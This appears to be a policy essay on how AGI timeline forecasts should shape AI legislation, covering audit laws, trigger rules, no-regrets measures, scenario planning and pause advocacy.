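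Illinois legislators heard a version of this objection in May 2026, while considering Senate Bill 315, which makes the largest AI developers hire independent auditors. According to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Ninia Linero of the industry group TechNet told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards existed. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. His answer shows that auditors are available, but not that two of them would reach the same verdict. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, though, because the auditors check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, which is easier than judging whether its AI is safe.

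A government may also learn something by waiting. Suppose a report due in three months has an even chance of showing that the measure costing 20 is unnecessary. Waiting for it saves 10 on average. If the delay adds a 5% chance that the event comes before the law takes effect, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5, so the government should wait. But if waiting means missing the legislative session and raises the added chance to 35%, the expected loss is 17.5, and the government should act now.

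This matters because evidence about AI is arriving quickly and is mixed. Naam found that the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If Anthropic were about to publish similar data, a legislator undecided about a pause would have a good reason to wait for it, but little reason to delay a cheap measure, since the data would be unlikely to push *p* below 2%.

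### How long laws take

The second premise of most arguments from a date is that policy takes time, and recent AI laws show how much.

| Law | Starting point | Duties begin | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed June 2025 | 1 January 2027 | About 18 months |
| Illinois SB 315, independent audits | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | Almost 18 months |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 40 months |
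| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside products | In force 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 48 months |

In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models. She signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. To prepare, the state had opened a registration portal for developers by late November, and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

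The Illinois act also takes effect in January 2027, but its audits start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that this gives developers time to work out how to comply. If a company grows large enough to qualify later, its audit duty begins 90 days after it qualifies or in January 2028, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

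The wait was longer in Europe, where the AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and the first high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes an amending regulation that postponed them with effect from 27 July, six days before the deadline. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the delay was meant to give developers, manufacturers and regulators more time to prepare. The high-risk duties cover things like machinery, toys and lifts and weren't written to control a superintelligence, but they are a fair guide to how long detailed technical rules can take.

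If the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in mid-2027, New York's rules will have been in force for six months, but the Illinois audit duty and the European high-risk duties will not have started. If AGI arrives in 2050, all these rules will be more than twenty years old, and legislators will probably have rewritten them several times.

Despite that comparison, an early date does not always strengthen the case for passing a law now. Suppose Congress could pass a law in January 2027 that takes effect 18 months later, in July 2028, or could pass the same law two years later, to take effect in July 2030. If the law is useless once AGI has arrived, passing it early helps only if AGI arrives between those two dates. For the invented forecaster at the start of this report, whose most likely year was 2027, the chance of that is about 20%. The chance that AGI arrives before July 2028, too early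 for either version to help, is about 32%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose conditional median was 2050, gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by then. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year, or 4% between July 2028 and July 2030. With *B* at 50, a forecaster at 20% and a panel at 4% should both support a law that costs 1 and oppose one that costs 20, even though their headline years are 23 years apart.

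Very early dates strengthen the case for measures that can be taken quickly. The 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI before 2028 is a reason to want an agreement between companies, or emergency powers that a government could use within weeks, but not a reason to pass a law that starts in July 2028, which would take effect too late to help. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the earliest credible forecasts are right. They conclude that governments should begin at once and put the fastest measures first.

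### Measures that don't need a date

Policymakers can rely less on forecasts by choosing measures that would help under any of them, which is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. For example, a hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is better prepared for an attack, whether it comes from a superintelligent machine in 2028 or an ordinary criminal next week. Its managers can therefore decide to pay for backups without consulting AI forecasts.

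Officials and experts looked for measures of this kind at a meeting in the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on the discussion, which had about 80 participants, including the Democratic congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. They disagreed widely about when AGI would come, and some warned against basing policy on any single estimate. They agreed much more about "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful even if the forecasts were wrong. The federation's options include government staff who can test advanced AI themselves, war games about losing control of it, confidential channels for companies to report incidents, and an office to coordinate the response across agencies, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

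The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, helped organise the meeting and paid for the report. That could have biased the choice of participants towards people who worry about AGI. But the report's options are much milder than a pause, and the participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", which they thought unworkable because private companies do most of the research.

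Calling these measures "no regrets" is a slight exaggeration, because testing staff and war games cost money that a government could spend on something else. A bigger objection is that measures acceptable on every timeline tend to be mild. If an uncontrollable superintelligence arrives in 2027, a new coordinating office will not stop it, and people who expect a takeover think recovery would be impossible, however resilient the hospitals were. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this kind of takeover is very unlikely. A government can therefore choose these measures without settling the date, but it needs some view of the danger to decide whether they are enough.

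### Waiting for a trigger

A trigger rule is a policy that takes effect when AI reaches a measured capability or a specified event occurs, rather than in a predicted year. Like the bills before the new Congress, it can win votes from people who disagree about the date, since those who expect the capability in 2045 think the rule won't take effect for a long time.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible triggers for policy: AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would choose the trigger to suit the policy. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security rules should respond to what AI can do in tests. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses, although a government has to build the retraining and insurance systems years before it needs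 them.

The main objection is that a trigger may fire too late. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four and a half months, and that a rule takes 18 months to start working after its trigger fires, about as long as the American laws in the table. In that time, the length would double four times, to 16 times what it was. A government that wanted the rule working by the time AI could do a month's work (about 160 hours) would have to set the trigger at 10 hours. Most legislators would find it hard to explain why a machine that can do ten hours' work calls for emergency measures. Passing the law and hiring the inspectors beforehand would shorten the delay, which is probably the best reason to legislate before anyone agrees on a date.

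Measuring whether a threshold has been crossed also takes time. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If she is right, outsiders learned of it only after METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company. Others may read "dramatic" differently, which is a reason to write triggers as numbers.

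Tying a policy to a measurement also has problems. A trigger based on test scores may fire too early, because AI does better on tidy test questions than on real work, as Naam's data suggest. A trigger based on real work depends on records that companies control, and they have a reason to underreport if a higher figure would bring new duties. New York's law mostly avoids this by applying to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that is easier to check. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and more efficient methods could produce a dangerous model below the limit.

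Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic tripwires would work. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, and governments changed little in response to any one of these results. They want triggers to prompt a reassessment, after which officials would decide what to do. This avoids committing a government to a bad response, but it also lets officials reassess indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to make small, reversible steps such as inspections automatic and require a vote for a pause.

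### Planning for several futures

Military planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AGI the same way, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and working out a response to each. They warn against planning only for the futures that feel comfortable, and note that preparing for a hard case often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

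thezvi applies much the same test to the plans of people who worry about AI. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, because superintelligence may arrive that year. A plan that assumes the decisive events will happen in 2027, and has no fallback if they take longer, is bad too. An organisation that spent all its savings on a campaign in 2027 would fail this test, and so would one that spent the year setting up a ten-year research programme and did nothing else.

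The method helps people avoid being surprised, but it doesn't help them decide how to divide their money. A government with $100 million can't spend the full amount on both a crisis in 2027 and gradual change over thirty years. If its planners refuse to assign probabilities to the two futures, they may split the money equally, which treats the futures as equally important, or give most of it to the more vivid one. Either way, they are relying on implicit probabilities that no one has examined.

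Sarma and colleagues, like Saffron Huang, want forecasters to show which decisions would change the outcome. A forecast of 20% under present policy and 12% with tighter security at the laboratories would be more useful to officials than the 20% alone. Conditional forecasts like these would be even less certain than the original 20%, but officials could compare the eight-point difference with the cost of the extra security.

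### Does an advocate need a date?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks advocates spend far too much time on timelines. In her view, people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, so the remaining work is to campaign for a solution. She wants an indefinite pause on developing more powerful models until it is safe to continue, and would want it whether the latest forecast was 2027 or 2032. She argues that a strategy that changes with every new model is probably too fragile.

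She also describes people who abandon projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and often end up with something worse. Forecasts encourage this mistake because people treat the median year as a deadline. The invented forecaster, whose median is early 2030, still gives a 43% chance that AGI arrives after 2030 or never. In those cases, work that produces results in 2031 could be very valuable, and a project may do some good before its peak.

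Elmore's argument is strongest when applied to advocates who have already made up their minds. One reply was that most people who will make the important decisions have not, and that careful forecasts have drawn the attention of governments that would otherwise have been busy with other problems. Elmore doubts that forecasts are good at this, because they frighten people and lead them to quibble about the numbers. *AI 2027* offers evidence for both views, since Vice-President Vance took it seriously, but much of the public argument about it has been over whether its predicted year had slipped.

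The legislator she wants to persuade has another reason to care about timing, because a longer pause does more harm. Suppose a pause does 5 units of harm a year and would certainly prevent 50. If the danger is three years away, a pause that starts now will have done 15 units of harm by the time it is needed. If the danger is 25 years away, it will have done 125, and the legislator would do better to wait. Sarma and colleagues likewise list strict near-term safety requirements among the policies that make sense only if AGI is coming soon.

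Elmore could answer that 50 is much too low a value for *B* if the loss is everyone's life. If *B* is 1,000, a pause that works is worth 125, and the date matters much less. This position is consistent and explains why she can ignore most new forecasts. But the argument then depends on whether a pause would hold for 25 years, and whether people would still support it after ten years without a disaster. Someone who thinks a pause could last only five years needs a date to decide when to start it.

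### Citing a date properly

A legislator arguing for a pause might tell colleagues that experts expect superintelligence in 2027. Those colleagues couldn't check that or decide how much weight to give it. A better version might be:

In November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave estimates ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows its development. They also campaign for a slowdown. They brought their dates forward that month, mainly because of one study of one company. I support a pause if the chance is above 20%, and would withdraw my support if new evidence lowered it below that.

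This takes about half a minute to read aloud. It names the milestone and gives a probability, so nobody can confuse the milestone with AI that merely speeds up research or treat 2027 as a promise. If von der Leyen had done both in her budget speech, the scientists who objected would at least have known which claim they were disputing.

Colleagues who know the condition can see that the overall chance is lower if they think governments might act anyway, and those who know the forecasters' interests can look for a second opinion. The date of the latest revision is just as useful. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier between January and April 2026, so a speech written in the winter could have been badly out of date by the spring.

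People rarely include the last item, the evidence that would change their recommendation. Stating it requires the speaker to work out at least a rough threshold, and it gives opponents something to argue about besides motives. Some speakers will find that no date would change their recommendation, as with the Center for AI Policy's case for audits, and they can leave the year out.
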